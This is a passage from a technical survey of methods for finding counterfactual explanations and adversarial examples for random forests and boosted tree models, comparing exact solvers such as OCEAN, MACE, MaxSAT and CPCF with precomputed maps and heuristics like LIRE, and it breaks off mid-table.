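Cascioli and colleagues use this pattern to shorten the search. They first run some ordinary attacks, count how often each feature changes, and hold the rarely changed features at their source values. Any node that tests a fixed feature has only one reachable branch, so the program removes the node and its other branch. On average the method let only 19% of the features change, which made the exact attack 2.4 to 25 times faster.

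An adversarial example found this way also fools the full forest, because it keeps the source's fixed values and so follows the same branches. A failed search doesn't rule out a counterfactual, since the forest may have one that changes a fixed feature. The shortened search missed adversarial examples in 6.4% of cases on average and 11.8% at worst. Running the full search after each failure restores the guarantee of finding an example within the allowed distance if the full search can find one. It doesn't guarantee the *nearest* example, because the shortened search may succeed with a larger change than necessary, so its answer is only an upper bound on the smallest change.

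A forest can also have no nearby counterfactual for most inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested a random forest and an XGBoost model that detect attacks in network traffic. Both models still detected more than 99% of the malicious traffic when an attacker could query them and adjust the permitted features within a budget of 0.5. The attacker's search changed one coordinate at a time, so it could have missed evasions that need several changes at once. Solving the exact problem as a mixed-integer program confirmed that the models were robust within the permitted range.

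### Trees on the features of a neural network

Single pixels carry little meaning, so a tree that uses them directly is at a disadvantage. The best oblique trees on raw MNIST pixels have a test error of about 5%. A neural network first turns the pixels into internal features that better separate the classes, and its final layers turn those features into a prediction. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov used TAO to train trees that replace the final layers of two image networks, VGG16 and LeNet5.

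| | VGG16 | LeNet5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | photographs in 16 classes | handwritten digits |
| Internal features | 8,192 | 800 |
| Features the tree uses | 1,366 | 505 |
| Depth of the tree | 6 | 5 |
| Nodes, including leaves | 39 | 27 |
| Test error of the tree | 7.90% | 1.67% |
| Test error of the network | 6.79% | 0.61% |

Axis-aligned tests did much worse on the same features. A CART tree for VGG16 had 1,381 nodes and a test error of 21.2%.

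Hada and colleagues then used the trees to control what the networks predict. The internal features are never negative, and the constants in the trees' tests are close to zero. Setting every positively weighted feature in a test to zero therefore makes the score zero or less, which sends essentially every image to the left. Adding a small amount to the negatively weighted features keeps the score from being exactly zero. They combined these settings along a path to build a mask that sends any image to a chosen leaf, such as the one for Siberian huskies. The critical features in the masks numbered around 200 of VGG16's 8,192 and around 40 of LeNet5's 800. When they applied the masks to the networks themselves, the predictions changed as intended for most images.

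These masks aren't optimal counterfactuals. The paper mentions that exact search is possible on oblique trees but doesn't use it. Each mask has to work for every image, so it probably changes far more than is needed for any one image, and the experiments don't measure the minimum change.

Finding the minimum would be easy. The VGG16 tree has 20 leaves for 16 classes, so for most target classes the search would solve a single program with at most six tests. The features can't be negative, which complicates the dual in the same way as pixel limits do, but solving it would still require at most six multipliers and a clamp.

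The answer would be exact only for the tree. A point that just crosses one of the tree's boundaries may not cross the network's, so the changed features would have to be run through the network's final layers to check. There may also be no image that produces those features. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second problem for neural networks. Its method treats a decision boundary in feature space as a mirror, reflects the image's features across it, and uses a learned mapping to turn the result back into an image. A true reflection lands as far beyond the boundary as the original was in front of it, so it is about twice as far away as the nearest point on the boundary. Even if an exact minimum replaced the reflection, the smallest change to the features might not give the smallest change to the pixels.

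## Exact search in a forest of trees

In a forest with hard voting, each tree votes for one class, and the class with the most votes wins. With soft voting, each leaf gives every class a score, such as the share of its training records in that class, and the forest adds up the scores across its trees. XGBoost and other boosted models also add up scores. In all these models, the prediction depends on leaves from multiple trees, so solving each target leaf separately no longer finds the closest counterfactual.

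### Three stumps that vote

Suppose the bank replaces its loan tree with three stumps (trees with only one test) and approves anyone who gets at least two votes. Stump 1 votes to approve if income is 5 or more, stump 2 if debt is below 3, and stump 3 if debt is below 2.5.

This forest makes the same decisions as the loan tree. Someone with an income of 5 or more has one vote and needs one more, so their debt must be below 3. Someone with a lower income needs the votes of both other stumps, so their debt must be below 2.5.

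The applicant at (4, 4) gets no votes. The smallest squared ℓ2 distance that flips the prediction is still 2, at the corner (5, 3), but that corner isn't the closest point in any stump's leaf. The closest points that change each stump's vote are (5, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 2.5). The first two get only one vote each. The third gets two, because a debt below 2.5 is also below 3, but its squared distance is 2.25.

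Feature Tweaking builds each candidate from a single tree and keeps the closest one that flips the forest's prediction, so it would miss the corner. Parmentier and Vidal tested it on forests of 100 trees. On six datasets, its total ℓ1 distance was between 1.4 and 31.7 times the minimum, and on two others it found no valid answer.

### Counting the regions

An input reaches one leaf in each of a forest's T trees, so each region where the forest's output stays constant is the overlap of T leaf regions, one from each tree. If every tree has L leaves, there are up to L^T combinations. The three stumps have eight combinations, two of which are impossible because no debt is both below 2.5 and at least 3. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

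Most of those combinations are also impossible, but far too many remain. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the remaining ones for random forests trained on small datasets. Their program starts with the leaves of the first tree, overlaps each one with every leaf of the second, discards the empty overlaps, and repeats this for each further tree. The count never falls, because every region overlaps at least one leaf of the next tree. With fully grown axis-aligned trees, the count passed a million after a handful of trees. With oblique trees of depth 8, it grew more slowly but still exponentially.

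An axis-aligned forest with very few features is an exception. Its thresholds cut the input space into a grid, and the output is constant within each cell. One hundred trees with 31 tests each have at most 3,100 thresholds. With two features, the grid has at most 1,551 × 1,551 cells, or about 2.4 million, and a program could check them all. With ten features, the limit rises to about 8 × 10²⁴ cells.

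### Hardness and its conditions

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2016) note in *Extracting Actionability from Machine Learning Models by Sub-optimal Deterministic Planning* that Cui and colleagues' NP-hardness result for forests holds even if each action can change only one feature.

In *Extracting optimal actionable plans from additive tree models*, Lu, Cui and colleagues (2017) give a short proof that this search is NP-hard. They start from the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether any input satisfies at least m of K clauses, where each clause requires several yes/no features to have particular values. For each clause, they build a tree that votes "yes" only if the input meets all its requirements. An input that wins at least m of the K votes therefore satisfies at least m clauses. Adding trees that always vote the same way turns the threshold of m votes into an ordinary majority.

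The proof sets every cost to zero, so it shows that finding *any* counterfactual can be hard, whatever the distance. This difficulty doesn't arise with a single axis-aligned tree, because a program can simply list the leaves that have the target label.

Artelt and colleagues prove that even a very loose approximation is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an objective value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, where n is the number of nodes in the forest and p is any polynomial. The objective is Wachter and colleagues' prediction loss plus weighted cost, with squared error as the loss. The theorem assumes that every feature is 0 or 1 and that the forest averages its trees' numeric outputs.

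Their proof starts from a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 0 if the input satisfies the clause and a very large number if it doesn't, and the target output is 0. An input that satisfies every clause has zero loss, so its objective value is only the cost of the change. An input that fails any clause has a loss more than 2^p(n) times the largest possible cost. An algorithm with the guarantee would therefore have to return an input that satisfies every clause whenever one exists, which would solve an NP-complete problem.

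The huge factor thus arises when a method fails to find a valid counterfactual, not when it recommends too large a change. If there are d yes/no features and distance is the number of features flipped, every valid counterfactual is at a distance between 1 and d. Any valid answer is then within a factor of d of the minimum, whether it comes from a heuristic or is a stored applicant whom the forest approves. The theorem is bad news when nobody knows a valid counterfactual, for example because the user's constraints rule out all the stored records.

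For forests, deciding whether a counterfactual exists is NP-hard with continuous features as well as yes/no ones, because a continuous feature that the trees compare only with 0.5 acts like a yes/no feature.

Artelt and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to settle for a useful counterfactual instead of the closest one. But these results are for the worst case and concern forests built to encode logic puzzles. Experiments are needed to measure how long the search takes on trained forests.

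### Building the exact model

An exact method represents the whole forest in a single optimisation problem, and a solver chooses the leaves. Khouna and colleagues use the following version, and the other methods express the same conditions differently.

For each leaf ℓ of each tree t, let z_{t,ℓ} be 1 if the counterfactual reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. It reaches exactly one leaf per tree, so

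sum over ℓ of z_{t,ℓ} = 1 for every tree t.

The chosen leaves must also agree on the feature values. Otherwise the solver could count the vote of stump 3, which requires a debt below 2.5, for someone whose debt is still 4. So if z_{t,ℓ} = 1, the input must pass every test on the path to leaf ℓ.

Next comes the vote. Let p_{t,ℓ,y} be the score that leaf ℓ of tree t gives to class y, and let w_t be the weight of the tree. The total score of class y is

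s_y = b_y + sum over t and ℓ of w_t p_{t,ℓ,y} z_{t,ℓ},

where b_y is a constant that some boosted models include. The target class must beat every other class, so s_target ≥ s_y + ε for each other class y, with a small positive ε to exclude ties. With hard voting, each leaf gives 1 to its own class and 0 to the rest. Finally, the solver minimises the cost of the change, under any constraints that the user adds.

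### Why intervals are enough

A numeric feature can take infinitely many values, but an axis-aligned forest compares them with only a finite set of thresholds. The thresholds that all the trees use for the feature divide its range into intervals. Two values in the same interval pass and fail the same tests in every tree, so they lead to the same leaves and the same prediction. Replacing a value with its interval therefore keeps all the information that the forest uses.

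Searching over intervals also preserves the minimum cost. Once the solver has picked an interval for every feature, the prediction is fixed, and the lowest-cost input in that cell is the source clamped to it. The program can compute the cost of each interval before the search, so the solver chooses from a finite list. The cost function must meet the same conditions as for clamping in a single tree.

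Clamping fails with oblique tests, pair terms in the cost, or constraints that link the amounts of two features. In these cases, intervals aren't enough, and the model must also include the actual feature values.

For the three stumps, let i be 0 for an income below 5 and 1 for an income of 5 or more. Let j be 0 for a debt below 2.5, 1 for a debt from 2.5 up to 3, and 2 for a debt of 3 or more. Each stump has only two leaves, so a single variable z that equals 1 for a vote to approve is enough. The model is to

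minimise income cost(i) + debt cost(j),
subject to z₁ = 1 exactly when i = 1,
z₂ = 1 exactly when j ≤ 1,
z₃ = 1 exactly when j = 0,
and z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≥ 2.

The applicant at (4, 4) starts with i = 0 and j = 2. There are six cells:

| Income | Debt | Votes to approve | ℓ1 | Squared ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 5 | 3 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| below 5 | 2.5 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| below 5 | below 2.5 | 2 | **1.5** | 2.25 |
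| 5 or more | 3 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 2.5 to 3 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| 5 or more | below 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.25 |

Both minima match those of the loan tree, as they should.

Soft voting can change the answer even if every stump keeps the same test and the same favoured class. Suppose the leaves store these approval scores, and the bank approves when the total is above 1.5:

| | Score if the test for approval passes | Score if it fails |
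|---|---|---|
| Stump 1 (income 5 or more) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Stump 2 (debt below 3) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Stump 3 (debt below 2.5) | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Reducing debt below 2.5 now gives 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.4, and the bank refuses. Raising income to 5 gives 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.6, and the bank approves with the debt unchanged. The ℓ1 minimum falls from 1.5 to 1. A search has to use the deployed forest's voting rule, or it may return advice that doesn't work.

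### Satisfiability tests: MACE

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduced MACE, which turns optimisation into a series of yes/no questions. MACE writes the model, the constraints and the distance as logical formulas, and a solver decides whether any input in the target class lies within a distance δ of the source. If one does, the solver returns it and MACE tries a smaller δ. Otherwise, the solver has proved that every counterfactual is further away than δ, and MACE tries a larger δ.

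For the three stumps under ℓ1, suppose the search starts with the range 0 to 5. The answers are yes at 2.5, no at 1.25, yes at 1.875, yes at 1.5625 and no at about 1.41. After five questions, the minimum must be between about 1.41 and 1.56.

Each question halves the range, so about ten questions reduce a range of 1 to 0.001. MACE scales its distances from 0 to 1 and stops once the range is narrow enough. An error of 0.001 is negligible if the minimum is 0.2 but not if it is 0.002. This may be why Parmentier and Vidal, who ran MACE with a precision of 0.001, found its answers 10% to 20% further than the minimum on two datasets.

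MACE is the most general of the four methods. It accepts any model that a simple program can express, including some neural networks. This generality makes it slower, because each query to the solver is itself a hard problem and the solver is not specialized for forests.

### Mixed-integer programming: OCEAN

Parmentier and Vidal's method, OCEAN, expresses the forest as linear constraints with some 0/1 variables. Cui and colleagues had already done this in 2015, but with a 0/1 variable for every leaf and every interval, whereas OCEAN uses one for each level of each tree. The variable λ_{t,d} is 1 if the counterfactual turns left at depth d of tree t, and 0 if it turns right.

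To connect these turns to the leaves, OCEAN treats the input as one unit of flow that enters at the root. The flow into each node equals the total flow into its two children. At each depth, the total flow into left children is at most the branch variable λ_{t,d}, and the total flow into right children is at most 1 − λ_{t,d}. When λ_{t,d} is 0 or 1, all the flow at that depth goes the same way, so it follows a single path. The flow variables are then 0 or 1 without an explicit integrality constraint. For 100 trees with five levels of tests, OCEAN needs 500 branch variables, while the trees can have up to 3,200 leaves.

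OCEAN also uses fewer terms to connect the tests to the feature values. For a forest with a maximum depth of 5 trained on the Adult data, its constraints had 18,330 nonzero coefficients, compared with 163,605 in the older formulation. At a maximum depth of 8, the counts were 127,755 and 3.2 million.

Parmentier and Vidal compared the methods on eight datasets with 100 trees of depth 5. OCEAN took 0.5 to 3 seconds on average. Their version of the older program took 0.4 to 70 seconds on six of the datasets and exceeded the 15-minute limit on the other two. MACE took 16 to 41 seconds on four datasets and exceeded the limit on the rest. The older program was slightly faster than OCEAN on one small dataset, so the program's size matters mainly when there are many thresholds.

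OCEAN keeps the actual feature values as variables. It can therefore handle constraints that link amounts, and Parmentier and Vidal also extend it to oblique tests on numeric features.

### Weighted clauses: MaxSAT

Raevskaya and Lehtonen (2025) use only true/false variables. In a MaxSAT problem, *hard* statements must hold, while the solver can break *soft* statements for a penalty. The solver searches for the set of soft statements to break that has the lowest total penalty.

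The hard statements describe the forest. For each threshold, a variable records which side of it the counterfactual is on, and further statements keep these variables consistent. For example, a debt below 2.5 must also be below 3. The soft statements keep the counterfactual on the source's side of each threshold. For the applicant at (4, 4), they are:

- "Debt is at least 3", with a price of 1.
- "Debt is at least 2.5", with a price of 0.5.
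- "Income is below 5", with a price of 1.

The penalty for breaking each statement is the extra distance needed to cross its threshold after crossing any nearer ones. Lowering debt below 2.5 breaks the first two statements, so the total penalty is 1.5, exactly the ℓ1 distance.

ocean-py's *Weighted MaxSAT Backend*, the documentation of a public implementation, lists ℓ1 as the only supported cost. This seems to be a limit of the software, because the same construction works for squared ℓ2 if the two debt statements have prices of 1 and 1.25.

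Hard voting suits this method because "at least two of these three statements are true" is easy to express in logic. Soft voting requires the solver to add up decimal scores. Khouna and colleagues extended the method to soft voting by converting the scores to large whole numbers and the comparison to logical statements, but the resulting formulas are much bigger.

### Constraint programming: CPCF

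Khouna and colleagues' own method, CPCF, uses the interval model directly. It represents each numeric feature as a whole number identifying the interval that contains its value, and a lookup table gives the cost of each interval. A constraint-programming solver alternates between trying a choice and *propagation*, which deletes options that can no longer be part of a solution.

Suppose the solver has found the answer with an ℓ1 distance of 1.5 for the three stumps and is searching for a closer one. Raising income to 5 or more adds 1 to the distance, which leaves less than 0.5 for debt. Moving debt to another interval adds at least 1, so debt must stay at 3 or more. Stumps 2 and 3 then predict refusal, and one vote for approval isn't enough. If income stays below 5, stump 1 predicts refusal, so the other two must predict approval. That requires debt to fall below 2.5, which already adds 1.5.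 Neither case gives a smaller distance, so the answer is optimal, and the solver has proved this without listing all six cells.

Switching from ℓ1 to squared ℓ2 distance changes only the numbers in the lookup table, but it turns OCEAN's linear objective into a quadratic one.

### Comparing the four methods

Khouna and colleagues ran all four methods on ten datasets with 5 to 57 features. The standard forests had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5. For each dataset, they trained models with five random seeds and searched from 50 inputs per seed, for a total of 2,500 searches for each type of forest. Every search minimised ℓ1 distance and had a time limit of 900 seconds. The times include both building and solving the optimisation model.

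In experiments by Khouna and colleagues, MaxSAT solved the most searches in the least time on random forests with hard voting. On random forests with soft voting and on XGBoost models, CPCF came first and proved optimality for almost every input, while MaxSAT was inefficient. MACE doesn't support XGBoost and was much slower throughout, coming first in only one of 3,380 comparisons across all settings.

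These are median times for some of the soft-voting random forests, without the plausibility constraints that some users add:

| Dataset | Features | CPCF | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student grades | 30 | 1.4 s | 5.8 s |
| Seeds | 7 | 1.6 s | 20.2 s |
| Phishing websites | 30 | 2.1 s | 6.8 s |
| Adult | 11 | 4.6 s | 10.3 s |
| Online news | 47 | 6.3 s | 41.9 s |
| Spam email | 57 | 11.6 s | 61.9 s |

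Of the ten datasets, both methods were fastest on student and slowest on spam. CPCF was 2 to 13 times as fast as OCEAN. The kind of feature seems to affect the running time more than the number of features. All the features in the seeds and spam datasets are numeric, so they can have many thresholds, while most features in the phishing dataset have only two values.

Much of CPCF's lead comes from building the model faster. Without the building time, CPCF and OCEAN took similar amounts of time on soft-voting forests and XGBoost models, so someone who builds the model once and reuses it for many applicants would gain less from switching. Building time also helps explain why OCEAN took 10 seconds on the Adult data here but 1.2 seconds in the 2021 experiments, since earlier papers usually reported only solving time. Khouna and colleagues also gave OCEAN stricter numerical tolerances, and the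 computers and solver versions differed.

Vidal worked on both OCEAN and CPCF, so there is less reason than usual to suspect that CPCF, the newer method, beat a weak version of OCEAN. Still, the ranking depends on the solvers as well as the formulations. OCEAN ran on Gurobi, a commercial solver, and CPCF ran on Google's free OR-Tools. A new release of either could change the gap.

### More trees and deeper trees

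Khouna and colleagues varied the number of trees from 10 to 500 at depth 5, and the maximum depth from 3 to 8 with 100 trees. With soft voting and with XGBoost, CPCF's time grew more slowly than OCEAN's as either the number of trees or the depth increased. With hard voting, MaxSAT was faster over much of the range, but CPCF scaled better with the number of trees.

Making trees deeper can enlarge the model faster than adding more trees. A tree has up to 31 tests at depth 5 and up to 255 at depth 8. A forest of 100 trees at depth 5 therefore has up to 3,100 tests. Increasing the number of trees to 500 raises that maximum to 15,500, while increasing the depth to 8 instead raises it to 25,500.

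This explains most of an apparent contradiction in the literature. Parmentier and Vidal write that OCEAN scales to large forests, and even their hardest case, with 500 trees, took less than two minutes. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada reply that such claims "just do not hold up". They tested OCEAN on random forests whose trees they had grown in full, with a limit of 500 seconds per search:

| Dataset | Average depth | Average leaves per tree | OCEAN, ℓ2 | OCEAN, ℓ1 |
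|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9.1 | 52 | 2.1 s | 4.6 s |
| Climate | 8.7 | 49 | 3.3 s | 4.1 s |
| Spam email | 31.8 | 596 | 75.5 s | timeout |
| Yeast | 23.6 | 734 | timeout | timeout |
| Letters | 27.9 | 4,201 | timeout | timeout |
| Handwritten digits | 34.1 | 9,369 | timeout | timeout |

All of these forests had 100 trees. Both sides are right about the forests they tested, but Lyu and colleagues describe fully grown trees as standard for a random forest, so the results at depth 5 are a better guide to forests deliberately kept shallow. CPCF may extend the practical range, but Khouna and colleagues didn't test it beyond depth 8. For larger forests, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada give up exactness and search only the regions that contain data points.

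### When the solver stops early

OCEAN and CPCF, like branch and bound within a single leaf, keep the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the smallest change. If the search runs out of time, the bound still limits how far that counterfactual can be from the optimum. The refused applicant can use the counterfactual, and the lower bound alone is enough for a robustness guarantee.

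CPCF found good answers sooner than OCEAN in the 2026 experiments, especially on random forests. The comparison covers only inputs that both methods eventually solved, but these were more than 99% of the total.

MACE also has a lower bound after each query the solver answers "no" and a valid input after each "yes". If the solver stops partway through a query, MACE keeps the range from the previous one. The public MaxSAT implementation returns only a final solution, so a user who stops it early gets no counterfactual. Its solver, RC2, rules out increasingly large total penalties until it reaches one at which a valid input exists.

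## Answering many queries on the same forest

OCEAN, CPCF and the other exact solvers start a new search for every query, so a bank that uses one forest for thousands of applicants searches the same trees thousands of times. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna and colleagues do most of the computation once, in advance. They turn the forest into a list of labelled boxes, arranged so that a program can quickly find the nearest one with the target label. This preparation saves time overall only if the bank has enough queries before it retrains the forest, because a new forest needs a new list.

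### One list of boxes for the whole forest

Neighbouring regions of a forest often have the same label, and merging them shortens the list. The three voting stumps divide the loan applicants into six regions. Merging leaves four, which are the rectangles of the original loan tree.

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal and Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm that converts any random forest into the smallest single tree that makes the same decisions. Each leaf of that tree is a box. Finding the smallest tree takes a lot of time and memory, so counterfactual maps use a faster procedure from the same paper, which preserves every decision but may produce more boxes than necessary.

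A program can now search the forest as it would search a single axis-aligned tree. But the list can contain millions of boxes, so clamping the source into every target box for each applicant would be slow.

Khouna and colleagues therefore build a KD-tree for each class, an index that repeatedly splits the boxes into two groups along one feature. Each group has a *bounding box*, the smallest box that contains all of its members. The distance from the source to the bounding box is a lower bound on the distance to every member, because every member lies inside the bounding box. The search always opens the group with the lowest bound. It stops when that bound is no lower than the distance to the closest box found so far, because no unopened group can then contain a closer one.

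### A query over five boxes

Suppose a larger forest allows more debt at higher incomes and approves applicants in five boxes. The distances are for the applicant at (4, 4).

| Box | Income | Debt | ℓ1 | Squared ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 2 | below 1 | 5 | 13 |
| B | 2 to 5 | below 2.5 | **1.5** | 2.25 |
| C | 5 to 7 | below 3 | 2 | **2** |
| D | 7 to 9 | below 4.5 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 9 or more | below 6 | 5 | 25 |

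The index puts A and B in one group and C, D and E in another, which it splits further into C alone and a pair, D and E. Under ℓ1, the search goes as follows:

1. The bounding box of A and B is 1.5 away. The bounding box of C, D and E covers incomes of 5 or more and debts below 6, so it is only 1 away. The program opens that group.
2. The group splits into C, with a bound of 2, and the pair D and E, with a bound of 3. The lowest bound is now the 1.5 for A and B, so the program opens that group next.
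3. Clamping the applicant into A and B gives distances of 5 and 1.5. B is the best box so far.
4. The lowest remaining bound is 2, which is more than 1.5, so the search stops.

The program finds the answer, (4, 2.5), without measuring the distance to D or E. Under squared ℓ2, the same index leads to C, at a distance of 2. The search stops there because the bound for A and B is 2.25, and the answer is (5, 3).

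The index doesn't depend on how distance is measured, so it works for any ℓp distance and any feature weights. Each applicant can have their own weights, including a prohibitively large weight for a feature they can't change. Boxes that no applicant could enter can be removed in advance.

The name "map" comes from a picture of the input space that colours every possible source by its nearest target box. The borders between colours are flat under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ but can be curved under ℓ2. Khouna and colleagues therefore don't draw the map, and instead use the index to find the nearest target box for one source at a time.

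### When the preparation pays off

Khouna and colleagues tested their method on five datasets, using random forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5. For each forest they ran 1,000 queries with the map and with Parmentier and Vidal's OCEAN. Times are in seconds. The last column is calculated from the average times, including the few seconds OCEAN needs for its own setup.

| Dataset | Features | Building the map | 1,000 answers, map | 1,000 answers, OCEAN | Queries before the map is faster overall |
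|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 619 | 1 |
| FICO (credit) | 10 | 0.9 | 17.6 | 1,273 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 467 | 32.1 | 42,983 | 11 |
| Seeds | 7 | 120 | 8.5 | 5,069 | 24 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 557 | 45.2 | 1,143 | about 500 |

Both methods return the exact minimum, so they differ only in time. On the diabetes data, the map took just over eight minutes, including its preparation, while OCEAN took almost 12 hours to do the same work. On the breast cancer data, OCEAN would have been faster for 100 queries.

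With a faster solver, it takes more queries for the map to save time overall. In Khouna and colleagues' comparison of exact solvers, CPCF took a median of 1.6 seconds per search on the seeds data. At that speed, the map would need about 75 queries instead of 24, though the timings come from different computers.

The index for the diabetes data has about 4.5 million nodes and takes up 3.2 gigabytes of memory, but an average query visits only 711 nodes. The COMPAS index has 280 nodes. Every diabetes feature is numeric, while all the COMPAS and FICO features are categories or yes/no values, which give a forest few places to split.

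Larger forests mostly increase preparation time. With trees of depth 10 on the breast cancer data, building the map took 595 seconds for 100 trees and 6,633 seconds for 1,000 trees, but queries still averaged less than 38 milliseconds.

The main limitation of these tests is that no dataset had more than ten features, whereas OCEAN and CPCF have solved problems with 57. The number of boxes can grow exponentially, and each new numeric feature adds a dimension along which the forest can split. The three datasets with slow preparation are also small, with 210 to 768 records. Trees stop growing once they have separated their training records, so a high depth limit may make little difference on data this small. On the breast cancer data, raising the limit from 8 to 12 hardly changed the preparation time.

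Better ways of merging a forest into one tree would help. *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees* (Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen, 2025) reports a method that is more than ten times as fast as earlier ones and produces trees of similar size.

### Stopping the preparation early

Khouna and colleagues also propose a budgeted version that stops after labelling a set number of boxes. It starts with the whole input space as one region and tries to prove that the forest predicts a single class throughout. For each tree, it finds the reachable leaf least favourable to that class, then adds up these worst cases. If the total still favours that class, it certifies the region.

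Of the three stumps, stumps 1 and 2 vote to approve everyone with an income of 5 or more and a debt below 3, so approval wins even if stump 3 votes against it. The program certifies this region without splitting it at a debt of 2.5. If the region includes everyone with a debt below 3, whatever their income, only stump 2 is sure to vote for approval, so the proof fails. The program then splits the region at one of the forest's thresholds and tries each part.

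The proof can also fail when a region has only one class, because the worst leaves of two trees may require feature values that no single input can have. The program then splits the region more than necessary, but it never certifies a wrong label. It starts with the regions that contain the most training records, and any regions left when the budget runs out are *unresolved*.

For each query, the program measures the distance U to the nearest certified target box and the distance L to the nearest unresolved region. Any target box that the program hasn't found must be inside an unresolved region, so

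min(U, L) ≤ smallest possible distance ≤ U.

Suppose the applicant at (4, 4) has a certified approval at a distance of 1.5. If the nearest unresolved region is 2 away, no unresolved point can be closer than the approval, so 1.5 is the exact minimum. If the nearest unresolved region is 1.2 away, the minimum is between 1.2 and 1.5, so the certified approval is at most 0.3 farther than necessary.

These are the results for forests of 1,000 trees with a maximum depth of 10. The ratio is the average distance divided by the exact minimum.

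| Budget | Breast cancer: preparation | Proved optimal | Ratio | Diabetes: preparation | Proved optimal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 boxes | 17 s | 7.6% | 1.11 | 51 s | 0% | 1.74 |
| 100,000 boxes | 101 s | 63.8% | 1.01 | 148 s | 44.0% | 1.07 |
| 1,000,000 boxes | 180 s | 100% | 1.00 | 303 s | 100% | 1.00 |
| Full map | 6,633 s | 100% | 1.00 | 2,199 s | 100% | 1.00 |

Limiting the preparation to a million boxes cut its time on the breast cancer data from 6,633 seconds to 180, and the program still proved every answer optimal. It also did so for every other forest that Khouna and colleagues tried with this budget. With smaller budgets, the answers were often closer to optimal than the program could prove. With 10,000 boxes on the breast cancer data, the answers were on average only 11% farther away than the optimal ones, but the program could prove fewer than one in twelve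 optimal.

The new way of certifying regions seems to be much more efficient on some data even without a limit on the number of boxes, so stopping early may not be the main reason for the speedup. On the seeds data with 100 trees, budgets of 100,000 and a million boxes both took about 2.4 seconds and proved every answer optimal, while the original procedure took over 100 seconds. The larger budget would have taken longer if anything had been left to resolve, so the program probably covered the whole space with fewer than 100,000 boxes. On the FICO data with 1,000 trees, however, the new method was slower, taking 43 seconds compared with 11 for the full map.

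The budget limits the number of certified boxes but not the running time, so on a difficult forest, the program could split regions for a long time before it certifies many of them.

### Searching only where there are data

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* observes that the merged trees contain many regions that reproduce the forest's behaviour but don't help to classify real samples. An exact search can't ignore these regions, because the nearest counterfactual may be in one of them. LIRE, the approximate method of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, searches only "live regions", which are those that contain at least one data point.

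To prepare, LIRE runs every stored record through the forest and notes which leaf it reaches in each tree. The overlap of a record's leaves is a live region, labeled with the forest's prediction there. N records give at most N live regions, however many trees the forest has. For each query, LIRE clamps the source into every live region with the target label and returns the closest result. This always gives a valid counterfactual if the forest assigns at least one record to the target class and the user adds no constraints.

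Suppose the bank uses the three stumps, and its only approved record is at (7, 2.8). That record's region covers incomes of 5 or more and debts from 2.5 to 3. For the applicant at (4, 4), LIRE returns the corner (5, 3), at an ℓ1 distance of 2. It misses the minimum of 1.5 because no record has a debt below 2.5. Returning the stored record would give a distance of 4.2. LIRE can never do worse than the nearest stored record, since every record is inside its own live region.

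Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested LIRE on forests with fully grown trees. Most of these forests were too large for OCEAN. A query took about 0.2 seconds on the handwritten digits, with 55,000 live regions and 784 features. On a dataset with 2,400 features and a forest of 1,000 trees, it took 1.3 seconds. The nearest stored record was 1.1 to 27 times as far from the query as LIRE's answer, depending on the dataset and the distance measure.

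They describe LIRE's approximation as quite good, but they base this on small forests, with at most ten axis-aligned trees or about 15 oblique ones, for which they could check every region. Their results with 100 trees are less encouraging. On the three datasets that OCEAN could solve under ℓ2, LIRE's average distance was about 2.1 times the minimum for breast cancer and for climate simulations, and about 11 times for spam email. Even Feature Tweaking found closer answers on the spam data. These averages cover only ten sources per dataset, but a factor of 11 is large enough to take seriously.

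Adding trees makes the approximation worse because each live region shrinks as more trees split it, while the number of live regions can't exceed N. In a very large forest, a live region may be little more than a tight box around one record, so LIRE becomes almost the same as looking up the nearest record.

LIRE also works with oblique forests, which counterfactual maps don't cover, but it then has to solve a linear or quadratic program for each live region. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada trained forests of 30 oblique trees with TAO and measured ℓ2 distance:

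| Dataset | Records | Live regions | Time per query | Nearest record, relative to LIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 559 | 60 | 0.07 s | 1.23 |
| Spam email | 3,600 | 214 | 0.36 s | 2.57 |
| Letters | 16,000 | 13,238 | 2.6 s | 1.21 |
| Handwritten digits | 55,000 | 50,711 | 152 s | 3.03 |

On the first two datasets, many records share a region, which leaves few programs to solve. On the digits, nearly every record has its own region, so if a tenth of the regions have the target label, LIRE solves about 5,000 programs per query, at roughly 30 milliseconds each. LIRE came closer to the minimum in the small oblique forests than in axis-aligned ones, but for 30 oblique trees there is no exact minimum to compare it with.

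### How far heuristics miss the minimum

*Efficient and Effective Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forests* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) proposes EECE, which combines two of these ideas. Like Feature Tweaking, it builds candidates from the leaves of individual trees, but it uses the structure of the forest to decide which changes to try first. It also includes LIRE's live regions as candidates, so it can always return a valid answer.

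Khouna and colleagues used the exact minima from their maps to measure the errors of four heuristics on the forests of 100 trees with depth 5. The table gives each heuristic's average distance relative to the minimum, with the share of queries that failed in brackets; LIRE and EECE never failed.

| Dataset | LIRE | EECE | DiCE | Feature Tweaking |
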